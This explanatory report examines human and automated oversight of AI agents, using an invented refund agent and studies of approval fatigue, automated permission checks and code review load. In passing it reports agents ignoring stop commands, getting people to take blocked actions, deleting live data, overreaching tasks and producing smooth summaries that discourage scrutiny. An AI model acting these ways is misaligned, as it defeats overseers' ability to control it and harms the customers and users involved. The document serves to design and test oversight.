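| Backups out of the agent's reach | Backups sit in a separate account that the agent's login can't open | Try to delete a dummy backup with the agent's login, then delete a dummy account, restore it and time the restoration |
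| A stop outside the agent | A manager can revoke the login and end the agent's process | In the test system, start a long job, block all messages to the agent, press stop and count the actions that still go through |

The credentials test deliberately bypasses the model. If a tester asks the agent to delete an account and it declines, the tester learns only that the instruction worked once. IMDA advises deployers to attempt disallowed actions before deployment, and testers should make those attempts with the agent's login as well as through the chat window. The small refund requests have to arrive at the same moment because a badly built counter may accept two requests before it records either.

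A stop command typed into the chat is only another instruction, and agents have carried on after receiving one. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argued that an agent should be unable to block its own shutdown, and that shutting it down should also stop any other agents it has started. They also suggested that the agent prepare a fallback in advance in case it is stopped partway through a task. For example, if someone stops an agent after it has sent two of five meeting invitations, a script could notify the two invitees that the meeting may not happen.

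The refund agent has the same problem if it stops after cancelling an order but before returning the money, so the test should check what state the stop leaves the customer in. A rate limit also makes a slow stop less costly. If the payment service accepts at most five refunds a minute and the stop takes two minutes, at most ten refunds, or $1,000, go out after someone presses the button.

The World Economic Forum asks deployers to match every limit on an agent's authority to a technical control. They should then test whether they can pause the agent, revoke its access and roll back its actions in the environment where it will run. No critical limit should depend solely on another AI system watching the agent.

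Shavit and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an agent blocked by software limits from taking an action may get someone else to take it. The refund agent can't delete accounts, but it might be able to send the IT help desk a ticket asking for a deletion, and a busy technician could assume that a ticket from an internal system was already approved. Shavit and colleagues suggest restricting the agent's outside contacts to monitored channels. The integrator should also list everyone the agent can message and send them a few forbidden requests about dummy accounts to see whether they comply.

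### When approved steps add up to something nobody approved

Apart from the daily total, these limits apply to one action at a time. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that this is the wrong level for oversight. A person authorises a task in ordinary language, such as building a database, but the software checks individual operations, such as running a command. The harm comes from the combined outcome of many operations, and nobody compares that outcome with what the person meant to authorise. Huang imagines a record that lists 47 approvals but doesn't show what the approved operations lead to.

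Suppose a manager asks the refund agent to clear a backlog of complaints, and the agent issues 300 refunds of $90 over several days. Each refund is within the agent's limit, but together they total $27,000, which the manager might well have refused to approve as one sum.

Suppose a thief asks for a new email address on a customer's account on Monday and new bank details on Tuesday. The message asking the customer to confirm the bank details now goes to the thief. On Wednesday the thief asks for a $400 refund by bank transfer. A different clerk approves each request because it looks reasonable on its own, so the thief gets the customer's money without anyone having approved the three changes together.

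So the argument holds up, but Huang's cases are weak support for it. They include a coding agent that deleted live records and an Amazon tool that deleted and recreated a cloud environment. In both, destructive commands seem to have done most of the damage, and a login without permission to delete would probably have prevented it. Because these agents lacked basic limits on operations, the two cases are poor evidence about the harm that remains once a deployer has such limits.

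Huang points to software tools that have the user approve the desired end state before the agent writes any code. This would help with the backlog, because a manager could refuse a plan to issue 300 refunds totaling about $27,000, but not with the thief, whose requests arrived on different days and never formed a plan that anyone could review.

Approving every step in advance also defeats much of the purpose of using an agent. The World Economic Forum recommends agents for work where people can describe the goal and the constraints but not the steps, and ordinary automation where they can specify the steps beforehand. It makes more sense to approve the end state, provided that software then checks the result against it. Without that check, the approved plan is just another instruction, which the agent may lose. In one of Huang's cases, a user told her agent to suggest deletions and wait for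 her approval, but the agent's memory system dropped the condition.

Cumulative limits are easier to enforce. *AIP* (2026) proposes a digital token that an agent presents as proof of its authority. Whoever starts a job sets the permitted actions, a budget ceiling, an expiry time and the number of times agents may pass the work on. Each agent that passes the work on can narrow the permission, and a token that widens it fails verification. Enforcing the ceiling still requires a running total of spending, but *AIP* makes it optional for agents to record their costs. Two agents working under the same $500 ceiling could perhaps spend $500 each unless the payment service tracks their combined spending.

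A limit's effect also depends on what it counts. If the agent could pay into bank accounts and sent 40 refunds of $90 to the same one, the $3,600 total would stay under a daily cap of $5,000. A weekly cap of $200 for each receiving account would block the third refund. Neither cap would stop a thief who changes the bank details and then takes a single payment within both limits. A rule against paying into bank details changed in the past week would block that sequence, but such rules only cover sequences that someone has anticipated.

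*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, is more demanding. As Huang summarises it, nobody should assign a task unless software can verify the outcome automatically. The paper also proposes tokens that narrow an agent's authority when a task is passed on, though it presents its protocol ideas as illustrations rather than a finished system. Software can verify that a refund went to the original card and didn't exceed the price, but not that the company settled a complaint fairly, so a strict version of the rule would take disputed charges away from the refund agent. In Huang's view, an instruction without a formally specified outcome grants the agent a licence, which raises the question of who is responsible for what the agent does.

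Shavit and colleagues had already suggested a cruder remedy, in which an agent periodically times out until a person reviews its work and reauthorises it. This can catch a sequence of actions that nobody foresaw, but only if the reviewer sees the total change since the last review. A reviewer who saw only a list of steps that clerks had already approved would probably approve it with little scrutiny.

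Cumulative limits are the sensible remedy to start with, because they need no judgement from a reviewer and an integrator can test them in an afternoon. The company can add sequence rules as it learns how people cheat it.

### What the frameworks leave to the deployer

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues recommended that a human approve decisions too important to get wrong, such as large, irreversible financial transactions. They thought developers should bar agents from some actions entirely, such as controlling weapons, and that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those needing approval. They left open how a deployer should decide which actions need approval, given the model's measured reliability, and whether some, such as forming a legal contract, always do. The frameworks of 2026 add a lot of procedure but don't really answer those questions.

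Singapore announced IMDA's framework in January 2026, as Computer Weekly reported, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It calls for human approval of high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user has chosen to approve. International safety researchers have since repeated IMDA's list. IMDA's example of a critical step is a payment "above a predefined amount", but it leaves the organisation to decide the amount at which a payment becomes high-stakes.

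The World Economic Forum proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), which the deployer completes for each use of an agent, so an agent used in two workflows needs two profiles. The deployer must sort the agent's actions into the three categories and record each consequential action in a register, noting whether it is reversible, which checkpoint applies, who approves it and where to escalate it. The deployment owner and a designated risk owner must both sign the profile before the agent goes live.

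ACAP is the easiest of these frameworks to audit, since a register entry that names no approver for an action is plainly incomplete. But its effect on risk is still untested, because the World Economic Forum presents lower risk only as an intended outcome. The Forum also wrote the playbook with Capgemini, a consultancy that could gain if companies want help with the paperwork.

Huang complains that no major framework connects operations with outcomes, and criticises Article 14 of the EU's AI Act for requiring effective human oversight without specifying the level at which it must operate. The first complaint is slightly unfair to the World Economic Forum, which asks in its playbook for records that let a company reconstruct a consequential event from start to finish. But these records help mainly after harm has occurred. The playbook also mentions spending caps, though mostly to control what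 the agent costs to run.

Setting the same dollar limit for every company would make little sense, because a $100 mistake matters more to a café than to an airline. But if companies set their own limits, one could allow refunds of up to $1 million and still have a complete profile. An auditor can challenge a limit much more easily if the deployer has written down the reasons for it.

For the refund agent, that reasoning could start with the cost of review. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and spends 6 minutes on a refund costs $2. Suppose 2% of the refunds the agent would issue alone are wrong and the company loses the full amount of each. Suppose also, generously, that clerks catch 90% of wrong refunds and never refuse a good one. Reviewing a refund of A dollars then saves 0.02 × 0.9 × A dollars on average. That exceeds $2 when A is above about $111, so a limit of $100 is reasonable.

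The share of wrong refunds may rise above 2%, because once people learn that refunds up to $100 skip the clerk, some will start making false claims for $99. If the share of wrong refunds below the limit reaches 5%, review pays for itself above about $44, and the company should lower the limit. The formula doesn't work for account deletion, because a customer's lost records have no obvious price.

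## Do the people in charge notice and stop bad actions?

The $100 refund limit in the invented example is based on clerks catching 90% of wrong refunds. If they caught only 13.6%, reviewing a refund would pay for itself only above about $735, and the company would need another safeguard for smaller refunds. The lower figure comes from an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command. Refund clerks do different work from those testers, so a deployer has to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors rather than use either number.

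### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that people oversee AI systems mainly to reduce risk. An overseer must meet four conditions to do that reliably, and the paper counts her as effective only if she meets them all. She needs causal power (some action open to her would prevent the harm), epistemic access (she knows that the harm is coming and which action would prevent it), self-control (she is in a state to take that action) and fitting intentions (she wants to take it). How much of each is enough depends on the work.

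An integrator can turn each condition into a question and collect evidence on it. The tests here are for the invented refund agent.

| Condition | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | When an overseer refuses an action, does it stay refused? | Refuse ten test refunds on the clerk's screen, then look for them in the payment service's records |
| Understanding | Can she tell from her screen that an action is wrong, and what to do about it? | Give clerks old cases with known answers, show them only the review screen, and count the wrong decisions they identify |
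| Self-control | Does her attention last until the end of a shift? | Compare the share of test errors that clerks catch in their first and last hours |
| Motives | Does refusing cost her anything that approving doesn't? | Time both, count the forms each requires, and read the clerks' performance targets |

An overseer most plainly lacks power when the stop button is broken. Sterz and colleagues also describe workplaces that disregard an overseer's objections by default, and they call the choice to object there a "pseudo-option". A clerk's choice to refuse a refund would be a pseudo-option if the agent resubmitted every refund she refused until a colleague approved it.

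Much of an overseer's self-control depends on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control with job design, since people hold their attention better when the task is stimulating and they have some autonomy in it.

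An overseer's motives also depend on the job. If she must file a report every time she overrides the system, she may let a doubtful output stand when she has no good explanation ready. A clerk with a daily quota has a similar reason to approve doubtful outputs.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Originally, it asked the user before doing either by default. In auto mode, a second AI model, rather than the user, checks the riskier actions and allows or blocks them. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and published the experiment as part of its case for the change.

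A research vendor supplied the testers, who worked in an environment that existed only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. In Anthropic's case-by-case comparison, the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. That leaves 110 commands that got past both. Adding these testers behind the check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, a very small gain for the work of reviewing every prompt.

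Testers refused about 17% of prompts early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval, may not explain the whole drop. Testers who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so careless testers could make up more of the late results, and Anthropic doesn't report adjusting for that.

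A vendor ran this study on its own product and published it to support a change that lets the product run longer without interruption. The testers' own work was not at risk, and a programmer about to wipe her own project might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated are probably more careful than usual. These biases make the exact figure doubtful for any other workplace, but they would have to be very large to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

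### What a 97% approval rate can mean

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate could equally mean that nearly all the commands were fine. Each hypothetical case below has 1,000 proposals and a 97% approval rate.

| Agent and reviewer | Bad proposals | Bad ones refused | Good ones refused | Bad ones carried out |
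|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewer | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Good agent, reviewer who refuses at random | 30 | about 1 | about 29 | about 29 |
| Poor agent, overloaded reviewer | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |

An approval rate is useful once the company knows how often the agent is wrong. In the invented refund example, the agent is right on 166 of the 200 cases it sends to clerks each day, so a perfect clerk would approve 83%. If the clerks approve 97%, they refuse only 6 cases and approve at least 28 of the 34 wrong decisions.

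Users respond differently to Claude Code's plans for whole tasks than to its permission prompts, and reject 39% of the plans. They evidently read the plans, though a rejection may only mean that the user wanted something else. A plan is probably easier to have an opinion about than a permission prompt, because it concerns what the user is trying to get done rather than one technical step.

Many users had also stopped seeing most of the prompts. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had a standing rule that let the agent run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that requires approval for every step should check for such rules before assuming that people are approving the agent's actions.

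### How well the automated check does on real work

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

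This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Programmers who work on live systems may prefer to approve actions by hand, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm no matter how well they reviewed those actions. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm.

An earlier Anthropic test, reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, used 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee asked for. The check missed 17% of them (about 9 cases), compared with 11% in August. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, so the two results don't conflict. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set can't include anything that nobody noticed.

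In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check took that as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. A check could make the same mistake with refunds, by treating a manager's request to "sort out" a complaint as clear authorisation to pay $400.

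The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it interrupts far less often than a person would. Anthropic considers it an improvement for users who had switched off all prompts, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action. Its August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Independent experiments

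Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that people were better at catching errors than Anthropic's testers, though still not good. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, while in others it had either an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail or a silent one that broke a requirement but didn't make those tests fail. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

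Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed one. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, and seeing the tests pass probably made it worse. Their high confidence also means a company can't find weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

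Experience with agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners resolved 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

An obvious failure may make people more attentive for a while. Participants caught a silent fault 12 times out of 24 when it came in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 time out of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The size of the effect is uncertain because the numbers are small and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, even though Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the tasks.

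Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. Another saw only the actions a model sent them, which included all 7 overreaching ones. Members of the third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data.

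The group that reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, and the model-assisted group blocked 53.9%. The group that set its own rules did worst, blocking 97 of 245, or about 40%. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. All the groups reported feeling strongly in control.

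Whether some of these actions count as "overreach" is a matter of taste. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport that the task hadn't asked for, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, so the 59.6% does not measure how often people catch harm. The experiment does undermine the idea that letting people write their own rules protects them, at least when "ask" is one of the options. Only the difference from the approve-everything group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

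These people had an easier job than Anthropic's testers in some ways. Yan described each action in plain language and showed at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions overreached. The testers had to spot a single bad command in a long run of routine ones. A deployer's reviewers will probably do better in short sessions with readable screens and frequent errors, and worse as the agent improves and errors become rare.

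All of this evidence comes from staged tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field because most of the literature is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Approving each step is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session users do so in more than 40%. Over time they also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

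Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve actions beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people stop paying attention once they trust the agent.

But the figures can't show that experienced users catch more bad actions. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway. The default settings also pushed new users towards approving each action. And many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Finding out whether people interrupt at the right moments would require a count of the bad actions they let pass, which these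 data don't include.

Interrupting an agent also works better in programming than in most other jobs, because programmers can test code and usually restore an earlier version. A refund clerk may notice a mistake only after the money has been paid.

The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, and an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask.

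### What happens to reviewers over the years

The experiments last minutes or hours, but a clerk may review an agent's work for years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" argument to AI agents. As an automated system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, so she is less prepared for the rare, difficult cases left to her.

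In the invented refund company, a clerk used to decide about 80 requests a day and learned what an ordinary one looks like. Now the agent handles the ordinary requests, and the clerk sees only those where its confidence was lowest. After a few years, some of her colleagues will never have decided a request without seeing the agent's suggestion.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing automated systems makes people worse at it. They cite research on loss of skill, weaker vigilance and overreliance among users of these systems, and developers' complaints that supervising coding agents is stultifying. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat users' approval as a sign of success and train models on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, later models could learn to produce smooth summaries that discourage questions.

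The general mechanism is convincing, but the evidence for lasting harm to people who oversee agents is still thin. One of the cited studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. But writing essays is different from reviewing an agent's work, and the study took its measurements during use, so it doesn't show a lasting loss. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a potential one. The skill gap that Dissanayake and colleagues found gives some indirect support, because it suggests that knowing the underlying work helps people catch faults, in which case losing that knowledge should make them worse at catching them.

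Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. The evidence from *Looks Fine to Me* is mixed. Frequent users of agents were no better at finding silent faults, but participants' success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. People may well adapt if someone tells them what they missed, but in an ordinary job this often doesn't happen.

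Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that better tools are necessary, but point out that reading an explanation uses the attention reviewers are already running out of, and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. A better interface also can't make up for shifts that are too long or reviewers who don't know the work.

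Nobody has yet shown that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary, and training models on human preferences relies on the same fallible judgement as oversight does. Deployers hardly need to settle whether future models will need oversight, since they have to decide what to do with the agents they can buy now.

### How to measure reviewers

A planted error is a known mistake that the deployer places among real cases to test whether reviewers catch it. Mitchell and colleagues call such items canaries and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, rotation or retraining for the reviewer. Planted errors are the most direct available measure because the deployer knows the right answer.

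The hypothetical refund company could plant two wrong refunds a day among its 200 daily reviews, which would give it 40 results after 20 working days. If the clerks caught 30, the estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 87%. The daily reviews take 20 staff-hours, enough work for three clerks, so each clerk would see about 13 planted errors a month. That is too few to rank the clerks but enough to reveal a serious problem with the review process.

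The details of a planted error matter:

- The payment software has to intercept a planted refund that a clerk approves, so that no money moves. The integrator should test this first.
- The errors should vary in difficulty. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 8% of silent faults in one task and 75% in another, so a single kind of error measures mainly how hard that error is.
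- Some should come late in the shift, given how far refusals fell among Anthropic's testers.
- They should stay rare. If clerks meet a planted error every half hour, they will look harder than they would in normal work, and the result will be too good.

Review time is easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complex. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the fault. If the refund clerks take 40 seconds to review both disputed charges and simple returns, they probably aren't examining the disputes.

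Records of overrides, in which a reviewer rejects or changes the agent's decision, can show whether reviewers still disagree with it and why. A falling override rate could mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have given up, and planted errors help to show which. The company should ask for a short reason for a random sample of approvals as well as for refusals. Otherwise it creates the problem that Sterz and colleagues describe, in which reviewers face paperwork only when they refuse. A second reviewer can then check whether the reasons fit the cases and flag inadequate ones, such as "Looks fine" on a disputed charge of $900.

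A stop drill tests people as well as software. Unlike the integrator's test of the stop button, it starts with an unannounced simulated fault and measures how long people take to notice it, find someone with the authority to stop the agent, and act. Suppose a clerk takes 20 minutes to notice the fault and 5 more to reach a manager, and stopping the agent takes another 2. Most of that delay comes before anyone touches the button. At five refunds a minute, the agent will have issued 135 refunds, worth up to $13,500, unless it reaches the limit on the daily total first. The company should run at least one drill when the usual manager is away.

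### Remedies and their costs

Reviewers who see the agent's answer first tend to agree with it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. This takes as long as doing the job. The refund example already allows 6 minutes for each review, but a company that had planned on one-minute reviews would need six times the staff. It could instead ask for a prior decision on one case in ten and use the results to keep comparing the clerks with the agent. Users may also dislike the method, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance.

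Batch review has the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all of it at once. This would show a manager the combined cost of the 300 backlog refunds. But one careless click can approve 300 mistakes, and the review comes too late to stop payments that have already left the bank. Reviewing the agent's plan instead is also risky because the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

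Rotation and breaks address fatigue most directly. They require more trained people and more handovers, and a clerk who has just arrived may not know that the same customer changed her email address on Monday. Clerks who rotate onto unaided work also keep their skills. Handling ten requests each without the agent would take the three refund clerks a total of 3 staff-hours a day, and their decisions would give the company fresh cases for testing the agent. That is a small share of the 80 hours a day the agent saves before subtracting the time these measures take, though a manager looking to cut costs will see 3 hours spent on work the agent could have done.

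Measuring reviewers closely is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A company may collect review times to protect its customers and later use them to decide whom to dismiss. The measures also lose their value once reviewers aim to meet them, because a clerk with a minimum review time can leave a case open without reading it.

Crude activity tracking could penalize the people who catch faults. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they resolved the silent fault, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They were presumably reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate success from failure, so there is little reason to collect them.

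The company can tell clerks that it plants errors, report results for the team as a whole, and keep those results out of pay and appraisal. But team results won't show which clerk needs training. Letting each clerk see her own record privately might help, since feedback seemed to improve performance in *Looks Fine to Me*, though a clerk who has stopped caring can ignore her record.

### When the automated check is the better reviewer

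If an automated check catches far more dangerous commands than people do, it is hard to defend keeping people in that role just so that someone has approved each action. Yan cites an independent stress test in which automated permission systems failed to escalate some actions that they should have when requests were deliberately ambiguous. But the systems have to be compared with how people actually review, and people review badly over long runs of routine prompts.

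A check that catches more doesn't make anyone accountable for what it allows. The check isn't a person or an organisation, so no forum could question or sanction it for the 116 commands it allowed. Human reviewers can't always account for their decisions either. A tester who approved the command without reading it could say only that she clicked, so the log would show who approved it but not why.

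Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is morally responsible when she has power, understanding and self-control, and effective when she also has fitting intentions. On that account, a reviewer who can't follow what she approves is neither morally responsible nor effective, though how others should treat her is a separate question. *Don't blame me* (2026) found a matching pattern in how people feel. Participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

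The named owner can give a better account than the tester who clicked, provided she had the test results beforehand and the power to switch the agent off. She can explain why the company relied on the check, what it blocks, how often it misses and what happens then. Her account also covers decisions that no person saw. If she merely accepted the vendor's default, she is in much the same position as the tester.

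Two features of Anthropic's design make her task harder. First, a fast filter gives only a yes or no, and a slower stage reasons about an action only if the filter has flagged it. Anthropic says most actions pass the filter, so most allowed actions have no reasoning to consult afterwards. Second, the vendor writes the fixed part of the instructions. A deployer can define and explain its own trusted systems, blocked categories and exceptions, but it depends on the vendor for the rest. The deployer should at least record which version of the check allowed each action.

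People can still add something if they do different work from the automated check, though they added almost nothing when they saw the same prompts. The check's typical mistake was about consent, and the person who gave an instruction is a better judge than any model of what she meant by it. Claude Code already returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

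In the refund example, the check could screen every action while clerks continue to approve changes to bank details and read a random sample of the actions the check allowed. The owner would receive the number of errors the clerks found and the results of the planted errors. A company would probably cut the random sample first, because in most weeks the clerks would find nothing seriously wrong in it.

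## When do efficiency gains come at the cost of accountability?

A company that installs an AI agent saves time when the agent takes over people's work, and also when people stop checking that work, explaining it to customers and correcting it. Timesheets record both as hours saved, so a manager who sees only the total can't tell how much came from dropping the checks.

### The refund agent's hours

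Clerks at the hypothetical refund company used to spend 100 staff-hours a day on 1,000 requests. The agent now decides 800 of them without review, which frees 80 hours. The company's net saving depends on how much time it spends reviewing the other 200, auditing the 800 and correcting mistakes.

Suppose the company's clerks review carefully, spending 6 minutes on each of the 200 requests, or 20 hours in total. They also audit 5% of the 800 accepted decisions, which is 40 cases and takes 4 hours. These clerks are right 90% of the time, so 36 of the day's 1,000 decisions are still wrong, and correcting them at 20 minutes each takes 12 hours. The company spends 36 hours in all and saves 64.

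Now suppose the clerks spend one minute on each of the 200 requests, approve whatever the agent proposed, and audit nothing. Review takes 3.3 hours. All 50 of the agent's mistakes go through, and correcting them takes another 16.7 hours. The company spends 20 hours in total and appears to save 80.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Review and audit | Correction | Apparent saving | Wrong decisions a day |
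|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review, 5% audit | 24 hours | 12 hours | 64 hours | 36 |
| Nominal review, every mistake surfaces | 3.3 hours | 16.7 hours | 80 hours | 50 |
| Nominal review, half the mistakes surface | 3.3 hours | 8.3 hours | 88 hours | 50 |
| Nominal review, no mistakes surface | 3.3 hours | 0 | 97 hours | 50 |

If every mistake is eventually discovered, nominal review saves 16 more hours a day than careful review, but 14 more people a day get a wrong decision. At the clerks' wage of $20 an hour, that time is worth $320, or about $23 per extra wrong decision. Careful review is worth its cost if a wrong decision does more than $23 of harm, not counting the time needed to correct it. Many refund mistakes probably do, but much of the harm falls on customers and never appears in the company's accounts.

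The last two rows are plausible because a customer wrongly refused $40 may decide that arguing isn't worth the trouble. The company then keeps the $40 and saves the 20 minutes. As fewer mistakes come to light, the company appears to save more, even though it makes just as many.

If 2% of the accepted decisions are wrong, the 40 cases audited each day contain fewer than one mistake on average. Over 20 working days, the clerks would find about 16 mistakes in 800 cases, enough to estimate the error rate at roughly 1% to 3%. If the agent's error rate on those cases rose to 5%, they would find about 40. Without an audit, the company would have to rely on complaints to detect mistakes.

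The original 100 hours don't include the time clerks spent correcting their own mistakes before the company introduced the agent, so a fair comparison would add that time to every saving in the table. The totals also leave out the time clerks spend explaining decisions. If 20 refused customers a day ask why, and a clerk needs 15 minutes to find out and reply to each one, that adds 5 hours a day. A company that sends a standard letter instead saves those 5 hours, but the customers never get an explanation of the decision.

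### More code than people can review

Programming provides the best field evidence, because software companies record who wrote, reviewed and approved each change. A developer submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it is added to the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits. By the end of the study it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

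Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. AI doesn't account for the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same months, their main estimate of AI's effect was an increase to 1.46 times. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

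Total pull requests grew faster than output per developer, to 3.1 times the baseline. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its baseline, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

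The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also tripled. If the 89% and the baseline volume describe roughly the same months, the number that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold. People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but accountability applies to each change, and far more changes had no human reviewer who could answer for them.

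The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers handled most of the extra load with the quickest kind of approval. It doesn't prove that they reviewed in name only, because a reviewer may read the code carefully and still approve it without comment.

Delays followed the same pattern. The slowest tenth of all pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to completion at the 2025 peak, and less in early 2026. Among pull requests that a human reviewer had commented on, the threshold for the slowest tenth peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, above its earlier level of about 63. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by sending work around human review, since careful review never got faster.

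That complicates the productivity estimate. He and colleagues deliberately count the move to automated review as part of AI's effect, because it was part of how the company adopted the tools. That is sensible for measuring the change in output, but the 1.46 can't be read as time saved purely because AI wrote the code, since some of the gain may come from people no longer checking it.

The company's measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality caused by less human review, but it is not conclusive, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing it, and these measures miss security holes and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

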